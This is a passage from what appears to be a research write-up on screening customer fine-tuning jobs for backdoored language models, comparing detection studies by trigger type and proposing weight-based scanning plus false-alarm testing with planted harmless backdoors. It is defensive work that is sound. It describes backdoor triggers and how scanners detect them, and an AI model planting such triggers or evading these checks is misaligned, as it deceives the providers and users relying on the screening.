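| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | Topics, moods, fixed strings | A clean anchor and ordinary prompts, with some test prompts near the triggers |
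| Kumar | 0.36 billion | A year in the prompt | The base model and labeled triggered prompts |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 4 to 32 billion | Words, phrases, details about the user | Sparse autoencoders and known backdoors, then tests on others |
| Shen and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | Words, a year in the prompt | The harmful behavior and the training data |

The weight-based method seems best for screening every job. The provider already has the base model and can easily make clean fine-tunes, and after a one-time measurement on the base model, the method doesn't require running each suspect model. It can also identify a token for the auditing agent to look for in the training file, and the scanner's scoring step could then test the phrases that contain it. Matching activations requires an extra training run per model, so it makes more sense for the few models that other checks have flagged,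 particularly if the agent suspects that the trigger is a topic or a mood.

All of this depends on whether the weight signal survives in large models and in adapters, which a provider could test itself. It could plant harmless backdoors in trial jobs, train them with its production code, and count how many the method finds. It could also run the scan on models from past customer jobs to measure the false alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, it would need at least 299 clean models and no false alarms. None of the whole-model tests above used more than 13 clean models, but a provider with 10,000 jobs a month could collect 299 in a day. A few of those jobs might contain real backdoors, so someone would have to investigate each flag before counting it as false.
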